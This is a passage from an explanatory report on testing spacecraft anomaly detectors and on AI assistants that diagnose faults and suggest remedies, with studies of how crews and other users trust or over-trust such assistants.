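Pooling failures from several spacecraft gives more cases to test on. Goetze and colleagues cite a study of seven spacecraft over more than a decade that found fewer than 200 critical anomalies, or fewer than 29 per spacecraft on average. If a detector finds all 28 of 28 anomalies, the result supports a recall of at least about 90%, while finding all 199 of 199 supports at least 98.5%. The higher figure applies to a particular spacecraft only if its failures are as easy to detect as those of the others.

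Differences in normal behaviour can undermine that assumption. Alcarria and colleagues compared the two ESA missions using energy distance, which measures how much two sets of readings differ. They shuffled the mission labels 200 times, and no shuffled pair differed as much as the real one. The average channel's standard deviation was 13% of its mean on Mission 1 and 127% on Mission 2. The missions used different types of spacecraft, so the comparison is a reason to be careful about pooling data, but it doesn't show how much sister spacecraft differ. ESA had also hidden the channel names, so some of the compared channels may measure unrelated things.

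Even satellites in the same constellation may need separate detectors. *CLIF* (2026), which describes a detector for attacks on the radio links between satellites, uses a separate model for each satellite because a satellite's traffic and number of neighbours depend on its position. A shared model would have to allow for the full range of normal behaviour across the constellation, which could make it less sensitive to a local problem.

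A failure borrowed from a sister spacecraft is most convincing as a test case if both spacecraft have the same part and use it in the same way. But if ten sister spacecraft all had the same bearing defect, detecting all ten failures shows little about whether the detector can find other kinds of fault.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the detector runs on live data but nobody uses its output to make decisions. This is the best way to measure false alarms because it includes late data, new operations and all the channels that operators monitor. The SMAP pilot of Telemanom came close to a pure shadow test, except that operations engineers were using the system. During the pilot, Hundman and colleagues found a false-alarm problem that their five-day test records could not have revealed.

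Shadow operation gives much less evidence about recall. At six anomalies a year, collecting 30 takes five years, and the most dangerous kind may not be among them. Engineers may also overestimate recall if they investigate only the alarms, because they never learn about faults that neither they nor the detector noticed. To avoid this, the software can hide its alarms while engineers independently review the same period. Comparing the two lists afterwards shows what each missed.

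### Measuring again after a change

A test result applies to the spacecraft and the detector as they were during the test. Kotowski and colleagues list operating modes, mission phases and worn components among the causes of changing telemetry. In the simulated lift tests, detection got much worse when the amplitude or frequency of the driving motion changed after training.

More training data does not always help. In the ESA benchmark by Kotowski and colleagues, Telemanom without pruning scored 0.309 on six channels of Mission 1 after training on 42 months of data, but 0.178 after training on 84 months.

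New hardware, such as a replacement pump installed by astronauts, can suddenly change what is normal. A software update on the spacecraft can change sampling rates or the response to a command. Changes to the detector also matter, such as rounding a network's weights so that it runs faster on board.

After any of these changes, engineers can replay old failures and inject new ones within days, but they have to restart the count of silent days from zero. Thirty detections from before the change still count only if engineers have good reason to think the change didn't affect how those faults appear in telemetry.

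A running average can hide the effect of a change. Alcarria and colleagues' cumulative F0.5-score on Mission 1 was above 0.9 early on, when events were frequent and mostly of one class, but later settled between 0.7 and 0.8. Because the cumulative score still included the early successes, the score for the later months alone was probably lower.

### What an average score can hide

An average over all failures can look excellent even if the detector never finds the most dangerous one. The invented results below show how.

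| Failure | Detected | Recall | Range the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor dropout | 80 of 80 | 100% | At least 96% |
| Heater fault | 15 of 15 | 100% | At least 82% |
| Coolant leak | 0 of 3 | 0% | At most 63% |
| All failures | 95 of 98 | 97% | |

Three missed leaks are too few to prove that the detector can never find one, but they are reason enough not to rely on it for leaks. This weakness is not visible in the overall recall of 97%.

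Similarly, in the ESA benchmark, a fixed threshold of five standard deviations on all the monitored channels of Mission 2 found 99% of the events but, according to the reported figures, only 17% of the actual anomalies. Nearly all of the events were planned.

Engineers should therefore report recall separately for each dangerous failure, along with the number of cases. They can also weight each failure by the harm it would do. If a leak does 500 times as much harm as either of the other faults in the table, the three missed leaks account for 1,500 of 1,595 units of harm, or 94%, even though the detector finds 97% of the failures.

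## How does software get from an alarm to a suggested remedy?

Software has to find a likely cause before it can suggest a remedy. A detector reports an anomaly score and sometimes the channels that contributed most to it, but not the cause. To find a likely cause and suggest a remedy, software also needs information about how the equipment works, how it fails and what people can do about it.

The invented coolant pump runs at 5,000 rpm but delivers 3.4 litres per minute instead of 5. The cause may be a blockage, a leak, a worn pump or a failed flow sensor. Running the pump faster might push more coolant past a partial blockage, but if there is a leak, it would force out more coolant. If only the sensor has failed, the best response may be to ignore its readings.

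A triage suggestion is a program's proposal about how urgent an anomaly is, what caused it and what to do. The program can produce one using a table of fault signatures, a physical model, a search of past cases and procedures, or a language model that calls the other three as tools.

### Fault signatures

A fault signature is the pattern of readings that engineers expect from a particular fault. They work it out from the design, from tests and from past failures. For the pump, the table might look like this:

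| Cause | Flow | Pump outlet pressure | Tank level | Equipment temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | Low | High | Steady | Rising |
| Leak | Low | Low | Falling | Rising |
| Worn pump | Low | Low | Steady | Rising |
| Failed flow sensor | Low | Normal | Steady | Normal |

Suppose that, soon after the alarm, flow is low, pressure is high, the tank level is steady and the temperature is normal. A blockage and a failed flow sensor each match three of the four readings, so counting matches can't tell them apart. The normal temperature is only weak evidence against a blockage, because the equipment may not have warmed up yet. The high pressure is stronger evidence against a failed flow sensor, which can't raise the pressure.

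Bayes' rule accounts for this by multiplying how common each cause is by how probable the readings would be if that cause were present, then scaling the products so that they add up to 100%. The figures below are invented.

| Cause | Share of low-flow faults | Probability of these readings | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 15% | 45% | 6.75% | 84% |
| Failed flow sensor | 60% | 1.9% | 1.14% | 14% |
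| Worn pump | 10% | 1% | 0.10% | 1% |
| Leak | 15% | 0.1% | 0.015% | Below 1% |

The blockage comes out on top even though sensor failures are four times as common.

This method works badly for a fault nobody foresaw, because the probabilities of the listed causes add up to 100% even when the true cause is missing. Suppose a gas bubble forms in the coolant, as happened on the space station in 2007, but the table doesn't list gas as a cause. Flow and pressure fall, the equipment warms up, and the tank level rises because the gas displaces liquid. A leak and a worn pump each match three of these four readings, so the program would probably name one of them. Engineers can add an "unknown cause" row or require a minimum match, but then the program only reports that it has no answer.

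### A physical model

A physical model predicts what healthy equipment should do, and the program compares the predictions with the readings. The difference between a reading and its prediction is called a residual. A simple model of the coolant loop needs two equations:

pressure the pump produces = 8 × speed² − 2 × flow²

pressure the pipes need = 6 × flow²

Speed is in thousands of rpm, flow in litres per minute and pressure in kilopascals. At 5,000 rpm and 5 litres per minute, both equations give 150. With the faulty flow reading of 3.4, the pump equation predicts 177 and the pipe equation 69. The measured pressure then helps to locate the fault:

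| Cause | Measured pressure | Pump residual | Pipe residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 177 | 0 | +108 |
| Worn pump | 69 | −108 | 0 |
| Failed flow sensor (true flow is 5) | 150 | −27 | +81 |

A blockage violates only the pipe equation, and a worn pump only the pump equation. A failed flow sensor violates both, but both hold again when its reading is replaced with the true flow of 5. A leak between the pump and the flow sensor can look like a worn pump, so the model also needs an equation for the amount of coolant in the tank.

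This approach can locate a fault that nobody listed, because the model describes only healthy behaviour. If the pump failed in a new way, the telemetry would still stop matching the pump equation. Locating a fault without identifying it can be useful. In a request to industry for anomaly-response technology, NASA (2026) asks for diagnoses at several levels of detail, from a named fault to an unknown fault in a particular component or an unknown electrical fault somewhere in a subsystem.

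But the model can point to the wrong place if a fault violates one of its assumptions. Both equations assume the loop contains only liquid, so a gas bubble could make both wrong, and an engineer might then suspect the flow sensor. Someone also has to build such a model for each subsystem and update it as parts wear. For instance, a filter that clogs over the years raises the 6 in the pipe equation.

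### Past cases and written procedures

A program can also search the archive for similar events and for procedures for handling them. ESA's DrMUST, described earlier, searches telemetry. Many newer systems search written documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question.

Belo, Guimarães and Soares (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations*, describe the usual steps. Software cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, then ranks the passages by this formula:

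similarity = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*p*|)

Here *q* is the list of numbers for the question and *p* is the list for a passage. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose each list had only two. If a question about low coolant flow became (3, 4) and a report on a blocked filter became (4, 3), their similarity would be 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A passage on camera schedules at (4, −3) would score 0.

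A slower program called a reranker can then sort the best candidates again. On documents about space debris, reranking raised the share of highly relevant passages among the top three from 42.5% to 48.4%, as judged by another language model.

For an unforeseen fault, the search still returns the closest passages, even if none applies. A low similarity score can warn of a poor match, but a gas bubble and a leak may produce reports with nearly the same wording. The crew might then receive an approved procedure for the wrong fault.

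Belo and colleagues also tested how well a language model uses the passages it receives. They asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, 60 questions about ESA mission designs, each accompanied by the correct passage and four irrelevant ones. The model answered 56 questions correctly with the passages and three without any. By the method used earlier for detectors, the result with passages supports a true accuracy of at least about 85%.

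The four errors mostly came from missing context. One passage gave the area of a solar array without naming the ATHENA space telescope it belonged to, and the model's output was that the context did not mention ATHENA. Such an error is fairly safe because the operator gets no answer rather than a wrong one. But the questions were about design facts, and the test didn't cover search because the model was always given the passage with the answer, which someone diagnosing a fault can't identify in advance.

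### Daphne-AT

Daphne-AT, an assistant from Texas A&M University, combines stored knowledge of faults with written procedures. It covers life-support anomalies on long missions, when a crew can't wait for mission control. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the baseline version and its tests with crews in HERA, a NASA habitat on the ground that simulates long missions.

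The program works as follows:

1. It receives live telemetry from the system that simulates the habitat's life support.
2. It alerts the crew when a value leaves its normal range. Texas A&M Engineering gives a drop in oxygen concentration as an example.
3. It proposes likely causes.
4. It shows the crew a procedure for resolving the anomaly.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as items and links between them. Daphne-AT's graph has several hundred items (components, anomalies and procedures) and links, and the researchers took most of them from HERA procedures. One link might connect an air filter to the anomaly "clogged filter", and another might connect that anomaly to the steps for replacing the filter. A program can rank the anomalies in such a graph by how well their symptoms match the readings, as in the signature table, but Selva and colleagues do not give the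 rule that Daphne-AT uses.

Daphne-AT therefore has the same weakness as a signature table. Its graph comes mainly from existing procedures, so it has no entry for a fault that the procedure writers didn't think of. But each remedy comes from a procedure somebody wrote for that anomaly, so the program doesn't have to invent steps.

*Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes another limitation of the baseline version, which could not take in what crew members saw. A clogged filter and a faulty sensor can produce the same telemetry, and a crew member could tell them apart by looking at the filter. The team was developing a version that asks for such an inspection and combines the answer with the telemetry.

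Daphne-AT originally also had a voice interface, but it recognised speech much less reliably in HERA than in the laboratory, probably because of echo. It also confused words such as "two", "to" and "too", and crew members needed to talk to it while their hands were busy. Dutta and colleagues dropped the interface for that series of HERA missions.

### Language models that call tools

A language model can connect all of these methods by working as an agent, which means it chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. For the coolant fault, it could fetch the latest readings, run the physical model, search the procedures and write a summary for the crew.

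An agent has an advantage when a fault is new because its training covers far more than one spacecraft's documents. It could suggest gas in the coolant, for example, even if no table or report mentioned it. But it can also make up a cause, or even a reading, and describe it as fluently as a real one.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a complete chain of this kind in a NASA satellite simulator. Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, follow one fault through it:

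1. An operator cuts the output of one solar panel by half.
2. The battery voltage falls to 23.5 volts, below its limit of 24, and a fixed rule raises an alarm.
3. The operator asks for a diagnosis. The agent finds that the solar array voltage is also low, although the satellite is in sunlight.
4. It searches the operating documents, concludes that the satellite is generating too little power, and recommends switching off equipment that isn't essential.
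5. When the operator asks for a procedure, the agent finds the right telecommand and displays it with a reason.
6. The operator clicks "Confirm", the agent sends the telecommand, and the battery voltage falls more slowly or stabilises.

This shows that the parts can work together, but a single scenario with no accuracy figures is weak evidence of diagnostic skill. In the published account, the agent's reasoning refers to "the recently simulated panel degradation", information that a program on a real mission could not have. Campanelli and Hiebl leave measures of diagnostic accuracy to future work. They also report that ESA has deployed a language-model-based anomaly assistant on operational missions.

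*Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (Chou, Locke and Soldan, 2025) describes a prototype built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for the ground antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft. A detector flags unusual data, a second program rates their severity, and a language model writes an explanation for each flagged entry. One danger is that false alarms also get explanations, which may make them look more credible.

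EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite operator, tried four agents, mainly to help maintain its control software rather than to diagnose satellites. In *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications*, Vicente, Silva and colleagues (2025) call the work exploratory and give examples instead of error rates:

| Agent | Task | Results in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mofie | Answers questions from manuals, requirements and anomaly reports | Two good answers, one wrong procedure, one invented result |
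| Fiona | Operates the control system and satellite simulator on request | Two correct actions, one invented parameter value |
| Alex | Carries out flight control procedures step by step | Completed a simplified procedure with stand-ins for the real tools |
| Sara | Tries to reproduce reported software faults | Two reasonable investigations, one correct refusal of a task outside its scope |

Mofie's wrong procedure directed the user to features of the wrong system. The user still found the answer helpful and worked out the rest, but an astronaut in a hurry might follow such steps as written. Fiona's invented value is just as serious, because a diagnosis based on a false reading can be wrong even if the reasoning is sound. Vicente and colleagues attribute the invented value to the length of the conversation, how the program stored it and the limits of the model.

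### SpaceHMchat and its accuracy figures

The most detailed measurements come from tests of SpaceHMchat, an assistant for satellite power systems. Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System*, tested it on data from a ground rig that reproduces a satellite's power system and lets them inject faults. The program has four stages, each using a language model differently.

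| Stage | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the operating condition | Follows a decision tree written by engineers | 50 of 50 correct |
| Detect anomalies | Runs a detection program that the user selects | 49 of 50 tasks completed at the first attempt |
| Locate the fault | Chooses from 17 fault types, after training on labelled examples | 89.4% correct on more than 85,000 samples |
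| Suggest a remedy | Searches documents for causes, risks and repairs | 50 of 50 answers judged helpful |

The score for the second stage shows that the language model ran the detection program properly, but it doesn't measure whether the program found the anomalies. In the last stage, an answer passed if it was "helpful for guiding operations or decisions", so it could pass and still recommend the wrong repair.

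The 89.4% does measure diagnostic accuracy, but only for known faults on one rig. The more than 85,000 samples come from 17 fault types and aren't all independent failures. The instructions also give the model a list of possible faults, so it would probably label a new type of fault as one of those 17. Di and colleagues intend junior staff to pass difficult cases to experts, but the staff would first have to notice that the model's confident answer doesn't fit the fault.

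An error in the third stage can also spread to the fourth. In the published example, the user tells the program that a circuit supplying a piece of equipment is open, and the program searches for causes and repairs for that fault. If the fault is misnamed, the program can find real documents and give sensible advice about the wrong problem. At 89.4% accuracy, the name would be wrong in about one of every nine or ten diagnoses.

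The answers contained 965 citations, and the team traced 939 (97%) to a document. The team reports that the other 26 had lost their source labels but that their content was in the document collection. A traceable citation helps an engineer check the advice, but it doesn't show that the document supports the advice or applies to the current fault.

### A test with ten invented anomalies

de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, compared three language models on the choice of a response. They wrote ten scenarios based on their own engineering calculations for seven planned missions. Each scenario gave the model a description of the anomaly, the communication delay, the time available and a fixed set of options.

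The last column below applies the 95% bound from the previous section in both directions.

| Model | Correct | Accuracy the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8 of 10 | 49% to 96% |
| Qwen3-A22B | 6 of 10 | 30% to 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 of 10 | 22% to 78% |

Ten scenarios are too few even to rank the models. If the best and worst models disagreed on only three scenarios, and the best was right on all three, the difference could be due to chance, because one or the other of two equally good models would win all three a quarter of the time. The researchers made 180 requests, but these repeated the same ten scenarios, so they show how consistent a model is, not how it would handle new scenarios.

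The design also makes the task easier than responding to a real anomaly, because the correct response was always among the options, whereas a crew may have to think of it. A simple rule that always chose the most cautious option got none right, because that option was never correct. Some scenarios involved underwater mine-clearing vehicles instead of spacecraft.

The individual errors are more informative than the scores. In one scenario, a spacecraft's clock had drifted, and the best response was to tolerate the drift because an eight-minute correction would lose more scientific data than it saved. Llama and Qwen both chose to correct the clock, each stating 92% confidence. In another, DeepSeek continued full scientific operations on a probe that was 10% short of power.

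The models' stated confidence gave almost no warning of errors, averaging 0.84 for correct decisions and 0.82 for wrong ones. de Curtò and colleagues recommend majority voting instead. Voting removes occasional errors, but in the clock scenario two of the three models made the same mistake, so a vote among them would also have been wrong.

All three models came out between late 2024 and late 2025. Language models improved greatly during 2026, and the test included none of the leading models of late 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to what ground controllers could use now. Spacecraft computers, however, may be able to run only much smaller models. The average response time of 1.96 seconds was measured on a commercial cloud service, not on flight hardware.

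### When the answer arrives too late

ASTREA, an experiment by Thales Alenia Space, shows how slow a language model can be on a real flight computer. It ran on equipment outside the International Space Station in September 2025. A fast controller adjusts the speed of the computer's processor cores so they do as much work as possible without overheating, and a language model periodically changes the setting for how much the controller experiments with new behaviour. ASTREA doesn't diagnose faults.

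*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) used a very small language model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, running on a single processor core. Its replies took from 40 seconds to more than eight minutes. In a ground laboratory where temperatures changed slowly, adding the model reduced the number of times the computer exceeded its temperature limit in 24 hours from 89 to 51.

The station goes from sunlight to darkness and back every 90 minutes, so its temperatures change much faster.

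| Setup on the station | Times over the temperature limit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 66 | 24 |
| With the language model, 15-minute cycle | 82 | 33 |
| With the language model, 90-minute cycle | 22 | 9 |

With the 15-minute cycle, advice based on sunlit conditions could arrive when the station was already in darkness. Mousist then matched the cycle to the orbit, so that data from one orbit guided the next, which would be similar. The improvement with the longer cycle is large compared with the variation between runs, but the earlier deterioration is not, so part of that deterioration may be chance. The longer cycle also changed the controller's setting less often, which may itself have helped.

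A failure doesn't repeat every 90 minutes, so this solution wouldn't work for most diagnoses. The advice has to arrive early enough for people to check it and act within the time to effect. SpaceHMchat took about 49 seconds to locate a fault and just over two minutes each for causes, risks and repairs. Asking for all four one after another takes about seven minutes. That is acceptable if the coolant fault will overheat the electronics in an hour, but not if it will do so in ten minutes and the repair takes five.

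### What NASA asked industry for

In January 2026, NASA was asking American companies and universities for technology that could help a Mars crew respond to anomalies without help from Earth. The procurement website Starbridge dates the first posting to December 2025. The table lists the eight main functions NASA wants, with invented examples for the coolant loop.

| Function | Example |
|---|---|
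| Detect unusual patterns in telemetry, video, sound or other data | Flow no longer matches pump speed |
| Generate and rank possible causes | Blockage first, failed sensor second |
| Infer something useful about an unknown fault | The problem is in the coolant, not the pump |
| Predict later effects and their likelihood | The electronics will probably overheat |
| Estimate the time to each effect, with its uncertainty | 20 to 35 minutes |
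| Write a new procedure with the crew when no approved one exists | Redirect the flow to carry a gas bubble into the tank |
| Validate the procedure before the crew carries it out | Check that redirecting the flow won't overheat another unit |
| Present the diagnosis and the options under time pressure | Show the evidence, risks and remaining time together |

NASA also wants the software to use information from the crew, such as a smell of smoke, a test result, or a hunch that a suggested cause is wrong. The baseline version of Daphne-AT could not use any of this.

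The systems described here are furthest from being able to write and validate new procedures. Daphne-AT and the DLR agent take their remedies from existing procedures, and SpaceHMchat assembles suggestions from documents. None of them has shown that it can work out a safe sequence of steps for a fault that has no procedure. NASA treats writing procedures and validating them as separate projects. Validation has to check for later problems as well as immediate danger. For example, a procedure that fixes the pump but uses up the last spare filter could leave the crew unable to repair the next fault.

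For development and testing, NASA is using simulations, test rigs and station data from power distribution, urine processing and carbon dioxide removal. The request was for information only and offered no contract.

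## Do crews work better with an assistant, and do they trust it too much?

Students resolved more simulated spacecraft faults with an assistant than without one, but trained crews were not measurably faster. In laboratory experiments, a fifth to three quarters of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from an assistant that had been reliable until then. The participants were students, so how often astronauts would do the same is unknown.

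### Daphne-AT with students and with crews

Josan, Dutta and colleagues ran the first laboratory test of Daphne-AT, the assistant for life-support faults (*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*). The 12 participants had an average age of about 25 and a background in science or engineering. Each completed one session with the assistant and one without, with five anomalies per session. They worked in a virtual model of HERA, NASA's ground habitat, and followed the same repair procedures that HERA crews use.

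| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Situational awareness | 5.2 | 4.4 |

If the assistant had no effect, differences as large as the first two would each occur in about one test in 500. Participants also rated their situational awareness, meaning how well they understood what was going on around them, and the difference in those ratings narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. Texas A&M Engineering, summarising the team's later journal paper, also reports that participants resolved more anomalies in less time and with less workload, with no significant change in situational awareness.

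In the trials in HERA itself, by contrast, using Daphne-AT did not significantly change how long the eight crews took to resolve an anomaly. Each crew of four NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals lived in the habitat for 45 days. Selva and colleagues describe the first of these missions, in late 2021. Each crew member worked alone on six anomalies, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder ones, again using the assistant for half.

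Selva thinks training and experience explain part of the difference. The researchers had a limited stock of anomalies, and the HERA crews had more time with the assistant and more practice at resolving faults. This is plausible, since someone who already knows the right procedure gains little from a program that finds it. But the crews differed from the students in profession, practice and surroundings, so we can't tell from the trials which of these mattered. Giving students as much practice as the crews would help isolate its effect. The notes to an interview with Selva on the podcast network TWiT (2025) also list trust and task complexity as influences.

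The HERA result may understate the benefit on a real mission, where a fault could appear two years after the crew last practised for it. Daphne-AT relies on existing procedures, so it is probably most useful for documented faults that the crew has forgotten or never rehearsed.

Trust in the assistant was similar in the laboratory and on HERA missions. Josan (2024) reports in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* that the average trust score was 30.7 among students in the laboratory. Among 16 people on four HERA missions, it was 26.0 when they worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as a crew. The gap between the students and the HERA participants working alone is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

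### Seven months on the space station

Astronauts have also used diagnostic software in orbit. In an experiment around 2015, ISS crews took over some of mission control's work on two systems: an analyser that measures organic carbon in the drinking water, and 23 laptops. In *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, Frank, Iverson and colleagues report 22 sessions over seven months and an 88% success rate on the analyser.

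The software had three main parts for the analyser. IMS, the NASA detector that represents normal behaviour as boxes, looked for unusual readings. A second program, HyDE, diagnosed faults with a model of the analyser's parts. If two pressure sensors gave odd readings, for example, HyDE might identify both the sample bag and the hose as possible causes, then rule out the bag because a valve's position meant the bag could not affect the readings. A third program recommended when to run tests and maintenance.

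| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| IMS: is this run normal? | 52 of 59 |
| HyDE: is there a fault? | 59 of 59 |
| HyDE: which fault is it? | 2 of 4 |
| Scheduler: what should happen next? | 28 of 31 |
| Crew: is the analyser working properly? | 14 of 15 |

Frank and colleagues describe the 88% as the combined performance of software and crew, but it matches the first row, which gives the share of runs on which IMS agreed with NASA's experts. The experts judged seven of the 59 runs off-nominal. IMS flagged five of those, missed two and raised five false alarms, so it agreed with the experts on 52 runs. A program that called every run normal would also have agreed with them on 52.

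The diagnosis score of 57 out of 59 reported by Frank and colleagues also needs care, because it counts all the runs without a fault as correct diagnoses. HyDE correctly diagnosed two of the four actual faults. One error involved a defective buffer container, which nobody had anticipated when building the model. The software and the crew both recommended checking for water leaks. In the other case, HyDE attributed a high temperature to the analyser's chiller, but the whole cabin was too warm because of a failure elsewhere on the station.

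The crew judged 14 of the 15 runs correctly, including all 11 in which nothing was wrong. They recognised three of the four off-nominal runs and mistook the fourth for normal. By the method used earlier for detectors, this result supports a true recall of at least about 25%.

The crew's first use of the software on a bag sample was nevertheless a clear success. The analyser stopped because the bag was underfilled. The astronaut identified the problem, looked at the bag to confirm it, and called the ground with the correct next step. Earlier cases of the same failure had taken several rounds of questions between the crew and mission control, which a long radio delay would have made very slow.

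The experiment had no comparison period without the software, so it can't show how much the software improved the crew's work. It was also small, as the crews spent at most ten minutes a week on the two systems, and the analyser displayed 22 data items, compared with roughly 170,000 for the whole station. The researchers could not score the laptop part because nobody had established which of its dozens of alerts were correct.

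### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. It causes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by replacing a healthy pump that the assistant identified as faulty. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

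Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the original experiments with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half without. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the volunteers with the aid performed worse, responding far less often than those who relied on the flight instruments alone.

In a later experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which controlled oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide in the cabin. They first learned to diagnose seven faults by hand and had to pass a test. Then they received an assistant that diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. They could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible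 for ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a signal about twice a minute.

The researchers warned all the students that the assistant was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The assistant gave a wrong diagnosis after five or 20 correct ones. Half of the students had already seen it fail once, at the start of the session.

| Earlier experience | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
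|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Previous studies with the same simulation had found rates between 20% and 75%. The number of earlier correct diagnoses made no significant difference, which is surprising because one would expect people to become more careless the longer an assistant is right.

Of the 11 students who made the error, six had not checked all the information they needed. The other five had opened every relevant display, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. When a procedure requires a crew to check a diagnosis, a log of which screens they opened would therefore not show whether they had taken in the readings.

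Seeing an assistant fail seems to help people only with the kind of failure they saw. In an earlier study of 24 people, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some participants see the assistant miss faults during training. These participants later made fewer omission errors than the others, but were just as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Training would therefore need to include both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses.

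The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that both beginners and experts monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. A Mars crew dealing with a cooling failure would have such competing tasks.

Warning people about an AI's errors helps somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, asked 175 students to classify tissue samples for an invented disease. Some learned beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest received no information. Warnings about error led students to adopt less of the AI's bias. However, Reichenbach and colleagues had also warned their participants, and a fifth of those who had not experienced an earlier failure still followed the wrong diagnosis.

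### Have spaceflight studies given wrong advice on purpose?

Researchers can measure over-trust only if the assistant is sometimes wrong, because accepting advice that is always right is always the correct decision. They can either make the assistant give wrong advice on purpose or wait for it to make a mistake. Reichenbach and colleagues deliberately included wrong advice in a spacecraft simulation, and the Daphne-AT team has varied the assistant's accuracy.

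In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (2025), Dutta, Josan and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups and gave the groups assistants with high, medium or low accuracy. The assistant's accuracy significantly affected how well people diagnosed the anomalies, their workload and their confidence in their answers, but it had no significant effect on their trust in the assistant.

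That result is worrying because trust ought to fall when an assistant makes more mistakes. But with only about ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate drop in trust. The researchers also used a survey to measure trust as an attitude, which may not match behavior, since people can follow an assistant they distrust or check the advice of one they trust. People may have performed worse with the less accurate assistant because they followed wrong advice, or simply because they received less help.

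Another space-themed experiment, described in Aptima's *Award recognizes students for outstanding human factors research*, varied the reliability of a conversational assistant to estimate people's trust from their words and voice. Such estimates could one day let an assistant detect when a crew member trusts it too much.

All of this took place in laboratories. The published accounts of the HERA trials and the ISS experiment describe no deliberately wrong diagnoses. The closest case is the defective buffer container on the station, where the crew repeated the software's wrong recommendation. One accidental case is not enough to estimate how often crews accept wrong advice, and this crew may have had no better information.

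### Explanations can help or mislead

One possible remedy for over-trust is to have the assistant explain its diagnosis so that people can judge the reasons. *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (2022), by Dutta, Josan and colleagues on the Daphne-AT team, describes a test in which participants had explanations in one session and none in the other. The 2025 experiment used the same comparison. With explanations, people performed better, understood the situation better, trusted the assistant more, and were more confident in their own answers.

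Whether that extra trust was deserved depends on how accurate the advice was. The reported result averages over right and wrong diagnoses, so explanations could have improved performance overall while making some wrong diagnoses more convincing.

Studies of doctors suggest that this can happen. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, gave 220 physicians correct or incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays. Some advice came with a local explanation, which concerns the particular image, and some with a global one, which concerns how the AI works in general. DOTmed reports the physicians' accuracy:

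| Advice | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was right, but accuracy was 2.5 points lower with them when the advice was wrong. The difference between the rows is far larger, but we don't have the physicians' accuracy on the same images without AI, so we can't tell how much of that difference came from following the advice and how much from harder images.

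A skin disease study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared the effects of wrong AI answers with and without an explanation. According to Digital Health Insights, a wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by 14.6%, and a wrong answer with an explanation from a language model reduced it by 21.1%. The explanations often made people more confident in the wrong answer.

MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts trusted the language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the AI's answer without an explanation. People also relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming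 their own view.

Astronauts may not behave like the clinicians, even though they are highly trained. A crew of four can't be expert in every speciality that mission control covers, so for many faults, the person reading the assistant's explanation would know the subsystem only moderately well.

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, found that increasing the level of explanation did not always improve trust or accuracy, even for these specialists.

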